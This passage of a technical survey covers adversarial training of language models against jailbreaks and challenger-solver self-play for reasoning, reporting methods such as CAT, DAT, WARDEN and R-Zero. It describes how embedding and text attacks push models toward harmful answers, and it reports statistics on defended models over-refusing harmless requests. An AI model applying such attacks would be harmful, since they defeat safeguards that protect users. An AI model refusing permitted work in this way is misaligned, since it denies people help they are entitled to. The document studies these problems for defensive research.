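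TriPlay-RL's comparison comes from the fourth cycle, although its main attacker trained for 16 cycles. Narrowing may therefore have only been delayed, as it was at Tava's update 12. Or TriPlay-RL may prevent narrowing, because its defender trains for longer and its attacker faces several models at once, which also helped GPT-Red. Measuring ADR for TriPlay-RL's attacker before training and after each cycle would help settle this.

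None of these experiments tested whether a narrower attacker produces a weaker defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspected that it does, and TriPlay-RL's least varied attacker missed weaknesses in the stronger model. But a defender might learn enough from a few kinds of attack to resist others. A direct test would train one defender on varied attacks and another on the same number of narrow ones, with the same initial success rate, and then compare both on attacks from other sources.

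## Embedding-space attacks and the weight given to the hardest cases

Tava's attackers produced a narrower range of prompts as they learned which ones worked. Some methods avoid this because they have no attacker model. For each prompt, they run a new short search that changes the numbers the defender uses to represent it. Developers still have to choose the prompts and decide how much each one counts in the loss. One 2026 paper changes the choice of prompts, and another changes their weights.

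### Attacks on a model's internal numbers

Like Zuo and colleagues' attacker, an embedding-space attack adds a small vector δ to each embedding, the vector that represents a word or part of a word inside the model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, limit the length of this vector and find it with ten gradient steps:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

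Here x is a harmful request, ŷ is a harmful answer to it, and f<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the defender gives to that answer. Each step moves every number slightly in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. The resulting vectors generally don't match any words, so no user could type such an attack.

The main advantage of embedding attacks is speed. R2D2, an earlier method that trained on text attacks, needed 2,570 passes through the model to compute one attack, while an embedding attack needs 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 took about 299 times as many passes as the more compute-intensive of the two methods that Xhonneux and colleagues propose.

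Latent adversarial training attacks deeper layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) perturbs the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

Training against embedding attacks also gives some protection against text attacks. On 40 harmful behaviours, it cut the success rate of GCG, a standard automated text attack, against Mistral-7B from 87.5% to 17.5%. The success rate of PAIR, another automated attack, fell only from 90% to 77.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a correlation over only four models, so this is weak evidence that embedding attacks can stand in for text attacks.

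### Separate weights for robustness and usefulness

The defender's loss in these methods descends from work on image classifiers. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. Some inputs it gets wrong anyway, and others it gets right but so narrowly that a permitted change tips them over. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

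$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)+\max_{X'}\ \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The classifier's answer is the sign of the score f(X), Y is the right answer (+1 or −1), X′ is the altered input, and φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The left-hand term rewards correct answers, and the right-hand term rewards giving X and X′ the same answer. Because λ divides the scores, a larger λ puts less emphasis on robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the robustness term of TRADES as a KL divergence multiplied by β, so a larger β puts more emphasis on robustness.

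The TRADES paper illustrates the tradeoff between accuracy on clean inputs and robustness to attack. In its example, the inputs are points on a line, the right answer alternates between narrow strips, and an attacker can move any point into the next strip. A classifier that follows the strips makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but the attacker can fool it every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but the attacker cannot raise its error rate. Its defect is that it ignores its input, like the timetable model that sends every passenger to the ticket counter. TRADES approaches the strip-following classifier as λ goes to infinity and the constant one as λ goes to zero.

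*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar loss to language models. Its method, ALUM, adds to the loss α times the largest change in the model's output that a tiny embedding perturbation can cause, with α set to 10 for pre-training and 1 for fine-tuning. ALUM compares the perturbed output with the model's own output on clean text rather than with the right answer, because several words may fit a gap in a sentence equally well.

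ALUM improved ordinary accuracy as well as robustness. It raised BERT's score on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD from 88.5 to 90.8, while additional ordinary training that took about the same time raised it to 89.6. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the usual conflict between accuracy and robustness may arise mainly in training on labelled data.

A chat model has to do more than keep its output steady, because it should refuse the harmful request whether or not anyone has perturbed it. Xhonneux and colleagues' first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), therefore uses three terms:

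$$L_D=-\alpha_t\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\alpha_a\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\alpha_u\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The "toward" term makes a refusal y more likely under attack, and the "away" term makes the harmful answer ŷ less likely. The utility term trains the model on harmless requests x<sub>u</sub> with helpful answers y<sub>u</sub>. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the same division between an adversarial loss and a utility loss. Xhonneux and colleagues set the weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so λ is nominally 1. The game isn't exactly zero-sum because the attacker's objective is only to raise the probability of ŷ and doesn't include the other two terms.

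The away term is hard to balance because the defender can always lower it further by making the harmful answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when training lowered it too far. They therefore nearly flatten both the toward and away losses below chosen cut-offs.

Their other method, CAPO, needs no utility data. It uses a preference loss with a target:

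$$L=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^{2}$$

Here h is the attacked defender's preference for the refusal over the harmful answer, minus the original model's preference without an attack. With β set to 0.25, the target for h is 2, and the defender gains nothing by exceeding it. The paper prints a minus sign in front of this loss, presumably by mistake, since that would reward missing the target. In a version based on DPO, training became unstable when Xhonneux and colleagues also applied the attack to the reference model.

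Widely used knowledge tests can miss the over-refusal that these losses cause because the tests do not use the chat format. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 questions from the knowledge test MMLU in that format, Zephyr-7B without adversarial training refused none, the CAT version refused 217, and the R2D2 version refused 308. The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely, apparently because most harmful requests in its training data were blunt commands. Like AdvGRPO's defender, it could lower its loss by reacting to the style of a request.

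### The prompts that training leaves out

Even a perfect search for δ covers only inputs close to the prompts it starts from. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main limit on robustness is now the prompts missing from the training data. They distinguish attacks that exploit a quirk of one model from natural-sounding prompts that work on many models. They say standard adversarial training handles the model-specific attacks well, but its small, fixed datasets leave out most of the natural prompts.

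Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) uses a second language model to generate 1,000 varied prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. It keeps the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and applies embedding attacks to them. A KL penalty replaces the utility loss and keeps the defender close to its original answers on ordinary conversations. With Llama-3-8B, the two attack terms have weights of 0.5 each, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.45.

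The table gives attack success rates on 100 behaviours from a different dataset. "Generated prompts" come from the same type of generator that DAT trains on. Under "any attack", a behaviour counts as broken if at least one of five attacks succeeds. MixAT combines embedding attacks with text attacks. The last column gives the share of prompts answered on XSTest, a test for over-refusal.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | GCG | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
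|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attacks | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT has by far the lowest rate in the "any attack" column and answers as many XSTest prompts as CAT. It needs both of its parts, because using generated prompts without embedding attacks left the model open to another of the five attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered the "any attack" rate to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT, but the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, so the robustness came with a lot of over-refusal.

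Most of DAT's advantage comes from the generated prompts, and DAT was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. It did slightly worse than CAT against GCG. The results show that CAT and MixAT leave a large gap and that DAT closes much of it. The argument about coverage implies that DAT would do as well on natural prompts from another source, but these results don't show that.

An experiment that varied the number of unique prompts per behaviour supports the argument more directly. As that number rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest scores stayed about the same.

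Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the loss on their generator's prompts and the loss on real ones:

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

R<sub>pop</sub> is the average worst-case loss over real prompts for harmful answers, and R<sub>diff</sub> is the same average over generated prompts. M is the largest absolute value the loss can take, and ε measures how far the generator's distribution is from the real one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound is of little practical use for DAT. Two numbers between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so the bound is informative only if ε is well below 1, and nobody has measured ε. The away loss also has no lower limit unless it is clipped, so M is finite only with clipping, but Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs because they found that this improved robustness.

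### Giving harder examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the prompts of existing methods and change how much each one counts. CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the losses on all attacked prompts equally. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gives too little weight to the rare prompts on which the defender still does badly. Their method, WARDEN, adds another adversary, which shifts weight towards those prompts:

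$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\ \text{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_\theta]-\kappa\,\text{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}$$

P weights all examples equally, Q is the adversary's weighting, and L<sub>θ</sub> is the loss on an attacked example. The radius ε limits how far Q can differ from P, and κ adds a small penalty for any difference, which keeps the calculation numerically stable.

This approach, called distributionally robust optimisation, has been used in language processing before. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift*, trained a second network to represent the worst-case distribution. WARDEN does not need that network because an exact formula gives the worst weighting. By convex duality, the objective becomes

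$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big\}$$

where L<sub>i</sub> is the loss on example i in a batch of n. Write τ for λ + κ. When you differentiate with respect to θ, the factor 1/τ from the exponent cancels the τ in front of the logarithm, which leaves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla_\theta L_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(L_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(L_j/\tau)}$$

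Each example's weight is therefore proportional to exp(L<sub>i</sub>/τ). Suppose the timetable model has a loss of 1 on each of three questions and a loss of 5 on a question about the 00:10 train.

| τ | Weight of each easy question | Weight of the hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Equal weighting | 25% | 25% |

In WARDEN, as in TRADES, a larger λ puts less emphasis on hard cases, so raising λ to make training tougher would have the opposite effect.

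Zhang and colleagues set λ in two main ways. The "learned" version starts λ at 5 and updates it by gradient steps along with the model. The "optimised" version solves for the best λ at every training step. The derivative of the objective with respect to λ is ε minus KL(Q‖P), so unless λ reaches zero, the best λ is the one that makes KL(Q‖P) equal ε. In the timetable example, an ε of 0.1 gives a τ of about 4.3 and puts 46% of the weight on the hard question. With the same ε and a batch of 64, a single hard example among equally easy ones can get at most about 10% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under equal weighting.

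The optimised version also keeps the weights the same when every loss is multiplied by a constant, because τ grows or shrinks by the same factor. GRPO's normalisation similarly cancels a constant factor in the reward. With a fixed λ, scaling up the losses makes the weights more uneven.

### What the reweighting achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four chat models, using 40 behaviours from HarmBench and four kinds of attack: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, and the automated attacks AutoDAN and GCG. Before adversarial training, the average attack success rate was about 85% for Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, 11.3% for Llama-2-7B and 5.0% for Llama-3-8B. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate, followed by the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

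| Model and base method | Equal weights | WARDEN, learned λ | WARDEN, optimised λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, CAT | 7.5%; 90% | 3.9%; 100% | 6.3%; 97.5% |
| Zephyr, CAPO | 22.6%; 97.5% | 19.8%; 55% | 12.1%; 47.5% |
| Zephyr, MixAT | 1.3%; 97.5% | 0%; 100% | not reported |
| Mistral, CAT | 10.0%; 100% | 5.6%; 95% | 5.8%; 95% |
| Mistral, CAPO | 44.1%; 97.5% | 38.6%; 95% | 20.6%; 95% |
| Llama-2, CAT | 10.6%; 97.5% | 7.8%; 97.5% | 6.5%; 97.5% |
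| Llama-2, CAPO | 0%; 85% | 0.3%; 97.5% | 0.1%; 97.5% |
| Llama-3, CAT | 6.3%; 100% | 0%; 65% | 4.5%; 100% |
| Llama-3, MixAT | 3.1%; 90% | 1.3%; 100% | not reported |

WARDEN lowered the attack success rate in every row except Llama-2 with CAPO, where the rate was already zero. The largest drop was on Mistral with CAPO, from 44.1% to 20.6%. Even if the four attacks always succeeded or failed together on each behaviour, that drop would be more than two standard errors.

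WARDEN's gains over CAT are less certain. Zhang and colleagues also tested a released CAT version of Llama-3, on which attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the version they retrained from the public code. That five-point difference is larger than all but one of those gains. The released version also answered fewer harmless requests (85%, compared with 100% for the retrained version).

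The main drawback is over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues call it occasional and give Llama-3 with CAT as their example, but it was worse on Zephyr with CAPO, where the optimised version answered only 19 of the 40 harmless requests, compared with 39 for plain CAPO. Part of the drop from 22.6% to 12.1% may therefore come from over-refusal. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests changed by less than two points in most cases, but fell by up to 3.6 on Zephyr with CAPO.

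WARDEN can only reweight prompts already in the training data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot fill the gap that DAT addresses. A model can look robust by one measure and fail badly by another. Against a released MixAT version of Llama-3, Zhang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 3.1%, whereas Hu and colleagues broke 77% of behaviours with at least one attack.

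### Varying the radius and λ

Zhang and colleagues varied ε for Mistral with CAPO and found the lowest average attack success rate at about 0.1. At larger values, attacks succeeded more often, while scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. The researchers suggest that aggressive reweighting concentrates training on too few examples. This is plausible, since at an ε of 0.5 a single example in a batch of 64 could receive about a quarter of the weight.

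Another possible explanation is that CAPO's loss is squared, so it is also high when the defender has gone far beyond its target on a prompt. WARDEN may therefore give extra weight to prompts that the defender already refuses too firmly. Training on those prompts would make its refusals less firm, which could raise the attack success rate even without overfitting to hard cases.

The choice between a fixed, a learned and an optimised λ seemed to matter even more.

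| Treatment of λ, Mistral with CAPO | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 | 53.6% |
| Learned, starting at 5 | 36.9% |
| Optimised at every step | 20.6% |
| No reweighting (from the main results) | 44.1% |

The defender did worse with λ fixed at 5 than with no reweighting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strength of the reweighting has to adapt to each batch. The optimised version's advantage fits the point about scale, since CAPO's squared losses can start large and shrink a lot during training.

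The gap of almost 17 points between the success rates of the fixed and learned versions is harder to explain. In the published algorithm, λ changes at each step by its learning rate, 0.001, times the derivative given above. With ε at 0.1, it can fall by at most 0.0001 per step. Over the 360 steps that Xhonneux and colleagues list for CAPO, it would fall by no more than 0.04, and with 64 examples per batch it could rise by no more than about 1.5. The learned version should therefore behave much like the fixed one. Either the code updates λ faster than the published algorithm does, or results vary a lot from run to run. The published results have no error bars that could settle this.

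### When hard cases hurt

Most of the evidence that hard examples can do harm comes from image classifiers. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, 2020) describes robust overfitting, in which a classifier keeps improving on the attacked images it trains on while getting worse on attacked images it has not seen.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace the problem to hard images. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and identified the 10,000 images that models most often got wrong during training. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the adversarially trained classifier began to fit these hard images, and its accuracy on attacked test images began to drop quickly at the same time. Accuracy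 on the easy training images did not change, so the hard ones are the likelier cause. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly.

Their theory explains why attacks make hard images matter more. For a simple linear classifier, an image's influence on the parameters is roughly proportional to 1 − σ(d), where d is its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. This value is 0.27 for a hard image at distance 1 and 0.02 for an easy one at distance 4. An attack that moves both images 1 closer to the boundary raises the hard image's value to 0.50 and the easy one's to only 0.05. Adversarial training therefore gives hard cases more weight even without a method like WARDEN.

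Lee and colleagues found that removing the hardest images improved test accuracy, with a larger gain in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Since it is difficult to know how many to remove, they propose softening the labels instead. A typical label assigns 100% probability to the right class. Their method lowers that probability for harder images, which reduces the pressure on the classifier to memorise them. They report that this improved robustness while still using the hard images.

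Another remedy is to use milder attacks. In 2020, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed friendly adversarial training, which stops strengthening an attack soon after it fools the classifier instead of searching for the worst permitted change. Both remedies reduce the influence of the most extreme cases, whereas WARDEN increases it.

No language-model experiment described here clearly shows the same effect. WARDEN's sweep over ε comes closest, because robustness got worse once the hardest prompts had too much weight. But the sweep covers one model and one base method, and it doesn't track the defender's performance on training and new prompts over time, which is how robust overfitting shows up in classifiers. UniGame's accuracy also fell when its attacker became too strong, though its attacks were on images.

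DAT, by contrast, worked better with the most effective prompts than with the least effective. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, the defender resisted 78% of generated prompts at test time. With the 16 least effective out of 1,000, it resisted only 39%, even though both defenders were equally willing to answer XSTest prompts. Training on a single highly effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. However, the least effective prompts failed even against an undefended model, so the comparison doesn't show whether moderately effective prompts would have worked better than the hardest.

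Hard images and hard prompts also differ in a way that may matter. According to Lee and colleagues, a hard image is often an unusual member of its class or has the wrong label, so fitting it means memorising an exception. In CAT's training data, the right response to every harmful request is the same short refusal, so a prompt that still gets a harmful answer usually reveals a real weakness. The exceptions are requests that someone has wrongly labelled as harmful. A helpful model keeps trying to answer these, so their loss stays high, and WARDEN would give them more and more weight. The likely result is over-refusal. (Questions that no model can answer cause a similar problem for the systems in the next section.)

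## Challenger and solver: rewarding a chosen level of difficulty

In self-play for reasoning, one model, the challenger, writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to solve them. They correspond to the attacker and the defender, and a question with no right answer corresponds to the mislabelled request. But the aim here is to teach the solver mathematics or programming, and it learns little from problems that it always fails, so researchers build a preferred level of difficulty into the challenger's reward or instructions.

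### Two rewards for difficulty

A purely adversarial challenger earns a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate on a question. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions with a search tool, uses this reward, and so does *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a study of self-play on programming tasks.

The easiest way to earn the full reward is to ask something nobody could answer. If the timetable questioner asks when the first train leaves on 31 February, every answer is wrong, p is zero and the reward is 1. The solver gets no signal from such a question, since GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group. Systems that use 1 − p therefore need a separate safeguard against unanswerable questions. *Search Self-play*, for example, starts from a set of answers fixed in advance, so every question has at least an intended answer.

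A reward that peaks in the middle removes the incentive itself:

$$r(p)=1-2\,\big|p-\tfrac12\big|$$

| Success rate p | Adversarial reward, 1 − p | Target reward, 1 − 2\|p − ½\| | Variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the variance of a signal that is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It also indicates how quickly the solver can improve. Suppose a single parameter z sets the success rate through p = σ(z), where σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so a small step in z raises the success rate most when p is one half and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1.

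The target reward peaks and reaches zero at the same values of p as the variance, but it falls faster away from the peak. At p = 0.25, the reward is 50% of its maximum, while the variance is at 75% and the size of a GRPO update is at 87%. By this argument, p = 0.5 is the best target, but a question that the solver gets right a quarter of the time is nearly as useful.

*More* (2026) keeps the adversarial reward and adds one exception. The challenger earns 1 − p, estimated from eight attempts, but nothing if all eight fail. A question with true success rate p then earns on average

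$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

which peaks at p ≈ 0.26. The exception thus creates a target of about one success in four, and the number of attempts determines where it lies. With 16 attempts, the peak would move to 0.17.

PAIRED, a method from 2020, addressed unsolvable tasks earlier by having one agent design environments, such as mazes, for another agent to learn in. The designer's reward is the regret, which PAIRED estimates as the score of a second agent minus the learner's score. The designer earns nothing for an impossible maze, which both agents fail, or a trivial one, which both solve, so it does best with mazes that the second agent can solve and the learner cannot. Regret can therefore reward a question that the learner always fails, if there is evidence that someone can solve it, whereas the target reward gives nothing for any such question. But estimating regret this way requires training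 a third model, and it cannot distinguish a solvable maze that both agents fail from an impossible one.

### How R-Zero works

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the target reward to mathematics without any human-written questions or answers. The challenger and the solver start as copies of the same base model. Each iteration has three stages:

1. The solver stays frozen while the challenger takes 5 GRPO steps. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the commonest answer becomes the label. The share of answers that match it is p̂.
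2. The challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match the commonest one.
3. The challenger stays frozen while the solver takes 15 GRPO steps on these questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

The solver thus takes three steps for every one the challenger takes, whereas AdvGRPO gave its attacker a long head start. *Skill Self-Play* (2026), which trains models to use software tools and solve logic puzzles, also uses a 5-to-15 schedule for its tool tasks.

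The challenger's reward for a well-formatted question is

$$r=\max\Big(0,\;1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|-\lambda\,\frac{|C|}{B}\Big)$$

B is the number of questions in the batch, and C is the cluster of questions worded similarly to this one, as measured by BLEU. λ sets the weight of repetition relative to difficulty, and Huang and colleagues set it to 1. In a batch of 100, a question from a cluster of 25 therefore loses 0.25 from its reward. λ doesn't affect the preferred difficulty, which the difficulty term fixes at one half.

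The quantity p̂ measures agreement among the solver's answers, although Huang and colleagues call it the solver's empirical accuracy. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which uses the same reward, describes it more precisely as the vote share of the majority answer. The difference matters for questions that have no right answer. If the solver gives ten different answers, p̂ is 0.1 and the reward before the penalty is 0.2. But the reward favours questions with two plausible readings. Suppose the timetable questioner asks for the last train on Saturday night, and half the answers are 23:50 and half are 00:10. The question earns the full reward and passes the filter, and its label depends on which reading happens to win the vote.

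### The reported gains

After three iterations, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.58 to 49.07, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 49.18 to 54.69. The 4B model gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first iteration, according to the *R-Zero* project page. Questions from an untrained challenger raised its score by only 1.8 points, so training the challenger helped.

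R-Zero also did better in mathematics than *Absolute Zero* (2025), which has one model propose and solve programming tasks and checks the answers by running code. Absolute Zero scored 46.42 with the 4B model and 52.68 with the 8B model.

In the paper's table, the 4B model gains 4.8 points on general-domain reasoning benchmarks, but the abstract reports a gain of 7.54. The abstract's figure matches an average on the project page that includes the mathematics score and puts the untrained model at 37.38 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The paper's table leaves out mathematics and puts the same model at 50.58 on that test.

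Huang and colleagues also removed two components, one at a time. Without the repetition penalty, the 4B model's mathematics score was 3.3 points lower. Without the filter, it was 1.7 points lower, and the general-domain average fell from 31.15 to 26.69, close to the untrained model's 26.34.

### Why the gains reverse

When Huang and colleagues trained models of several sizes for more iterations, all of them eventually got worse. The smallest, a 0.6B model, peaked after the first iteration, and the 4B model peaked after the third. According to a later paper described below, the 4B model had fallen to 42.9 by the fifth iteration, nearly back to its score before training.

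One cause may be that the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and took GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver from the first iteration answered 59.0% of the first set correctly but only 47.0% of the third, so the questions did get harder. Over the three iterations, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%.

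When a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes the solver give it more often. Once more than seven answers in ten agree on it, the question no longer passes the filter and the challenger gets a smaller reward for it, so the solver may keep the mistake. Wrong labels alone don't explain when the decline starts, since the 4B model was still improving when more than a third of its labels were wrong.

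The choice of training data may matter more than the challenger's reward. *Survive or Collapse* compared several rewards with and without a strict filter on the tasks that enter training. With the filter, training was stable under every reward, even when the solver learned only from agreement among its own answers. Without it, training collapsed under every reward, and a solver trained on agreement collapsed faster when the challenger had access to the true answers, because the solver could reach agreement with itself most quickly on clean tasks. These experiments used programming tasks that a computer can check, whereas R-Zero's filter can only count votes, so it lets ambiguous questions through.

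### Questions that only look different

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, ICML 2026) attributes the decline mainly to hidden repetition. R-Zero's penalty kept falling during training, which suggests growing variety, but the questions were becoming more alike by two other measures. Li and colleagues call this the diversity illusion and describe two forms of it.

In the local form, the penalty covers only the current batch, so a challenger could reuse the same hundred varied questions in every iteration without losing any reward. In the surface form, questions differ in wording but require the same reasoning. One question might ask how many chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs, and another might ask the same about cars, motorcycles and their wheels. The two questions have little BLEU overlap, but both reduce to the same pair of equations.

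To measure repetition across iterations, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of its three closest predecessors. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. They instructed GPT-4o to count two problems as duplicates if both needed the same technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, so the percentages are probably too high in absolute terms, though the rise is still informative.

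R-Diverse adds a memory of earlier questions to the challenger's reward. Let m<sub>max</sub> be a new question's similarity to the closest question in memory, and m<sub>mean</sub> its average similarity to all of them. The penalty is

$$P=\tfrac12\,[\,m_{\max}-0.5\,]_+ +\tfrac12\,[\,m_{\text{mean}}-0.25\,]_+$$

where [·]<sub>+</sub> replaces negative values with zero. The left-hand term discourages copying a single old question, and the right-hand term discourages returning to a familiar area. A question with similarities of 0.9 and 0.35 would lose 0.25. Questions from earlier iterations also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget what it has learned.

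To measure how similar the skills required by two questions are, R-Diverse has a separate model translate each question into a short Python function that solves it, with neutral names such as x and n1 in place of chickens and rabbits. An encoder turns each function into a vector, and R-Diverse compares these vectors to compute both the batch penalty and the memory penalty.

Both penalties have a weight of 1, as λ was in R-Zero, but the weights may not have the same effect. Li and colleagues write the difficulty reward as the smaller of p̂ and 1 − p̂, which peaks at 0.5 instead of 1. If their code uses this version, the penalty for each unit of repetition is twice as large, relative to the difficulty reward, as in R-Zero's formula. But they attribute the same version to R-Zero, so the difference may be only in the notation.

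The scores below are averages over the seven mathematics benchmarks for the 4B model.

| Iteration | R-Zero | R-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.58 | 42.58 |
| 1 | 48.06 | 48.98 |
| 2 | 48.44 | 50.07 |
| 3 | 49.07 | 50.68 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 52.59 |

With the 8B model, R-Diverse reached 56.46 after five iterations, while R-Zero had dropped to 53.1. The share of duplicates under R-Diverse fell from 59% to 53%.

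The steady improvement that Li and colleagues describe depends partly on one small test. Between the third and fourth iterations, the 4B model's average rose by 0.95 points, while its score on the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 6.25 to 16.04. The average of the other six benchmarks fell by half a point before rising again in the fifth iteration. The evidence that R-Diverse avoids R-Zero's collapse is much stronger than the evidence that every iteration helps.

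Removing the memory penalty and the replayed questions lowered the final score by 2.97 points, and going back to a surface measure of similarity lowered it by 2.09. The version without memory is essentially R-Zero with a better measure of similarity, and it still scored 49.62. If that run also lasted five iterations, the better measure alone prevented most of the collapse. R-Diverse still takes its labels from the solver's majority vote, which suggests that repetition did more damage than wrong labels.

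The extra penalties did not move the questions away from the target difficulty. In each of the five iterations, the solver that the challenger trained against got between 47.0% and 50.5% of the new questions right, as judged against GPT-4o's answers. The questions still became harder over time, as shown by the first iteration's solver, which scored 55.0% on the first set and 41.0% on the fifth.

Two newer systems, *Learning What to Practice* and *Skill Self-Play*, keep R-Zero's narrower penalty, which compares questions only within a batch and only by their text. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead changes the difficulty reward, adding a bonus when several variants of the solver disagree about the answer. Like regret, disagreement can reveal a question that is easy for one variant and hard for another, but variants can also disagree because a question is ambiguous.

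### A challenger that receives a target difficulty

A challenger can also take the desired difficulty as an input. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025), the challenger receives a short Python program P and must write a variant Q that behaves differently on at least one input, and give an example of such an input. The solver sees both programs and must find an input on which their outputs differ. A computer checks each answer by running the programs.

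The difficulty of a pair depends on how many of N attempts by the solver succeed:

$$d=10\Big(1-\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N}\Big)$$

Here N is 10, so a pair that the solver gets right four times has a difficulty of 6. The program always prompts the challenger for a difficulty of 10. After measuring the true difficulty, it replaces the 10 in the prompt with the measured value and adds the example to the challenger's training data, so a pair that turned out to be easy becomes a correct example of how to write an easy pair.

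Most early pairs had a difficulty of zero. Training on all of them would mainly have taught the challenger to write easy pairs, so Miceli Barone and colleagues kept every pair with a difficulty of at least 5 and limited easier pairs to 20% of that number. WARDEN weights hard prompts within the loss, whereas this method selects hard examples before training, and only for the challenger. The challenger also learned to predict the difficulty of its own pairs.

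The challenger trained much more than the solver. For gpt-4o-mini, the challenger trained for seven rounds against an unchanged solver, and then the solver trained once. For gpt-4.1-nano, the challenger trained for six rounds. Each round restarted from the original model and used all the examples collected so far, to keep the model from drifting and to avoid overcounting the easy early pairs.

With both OpenAI models, the pairs became harder over the rounds, but the challenger still fell far short of the requested difficulty. The table shows the gpt-4o-mini solver's success rates on pairs from the final challenger, with the average difficulty each rate implies in brackets.

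| Source of the original programs | Untrained solver | Trained solver |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 75.99% (2.4) | 86.98% (1.3) |
| Held-out set | 88.37% (1.2) | 91.67% (0.8) |

After seven rounds of asking for a difficulty of 10, the average difficulty was 2.4 at best. Miceli Barone and colleagues say budget limits stopped them before the gpt-4o-mini challenger had converged. In a separate run with a small Qwen3 model, the share of pairs with maximum difficulty rose each round, which would have looked like success on its own, but the average difficulty fell. They think the model had learned a few hard patterns without getting better overall, and they abandoned the run.

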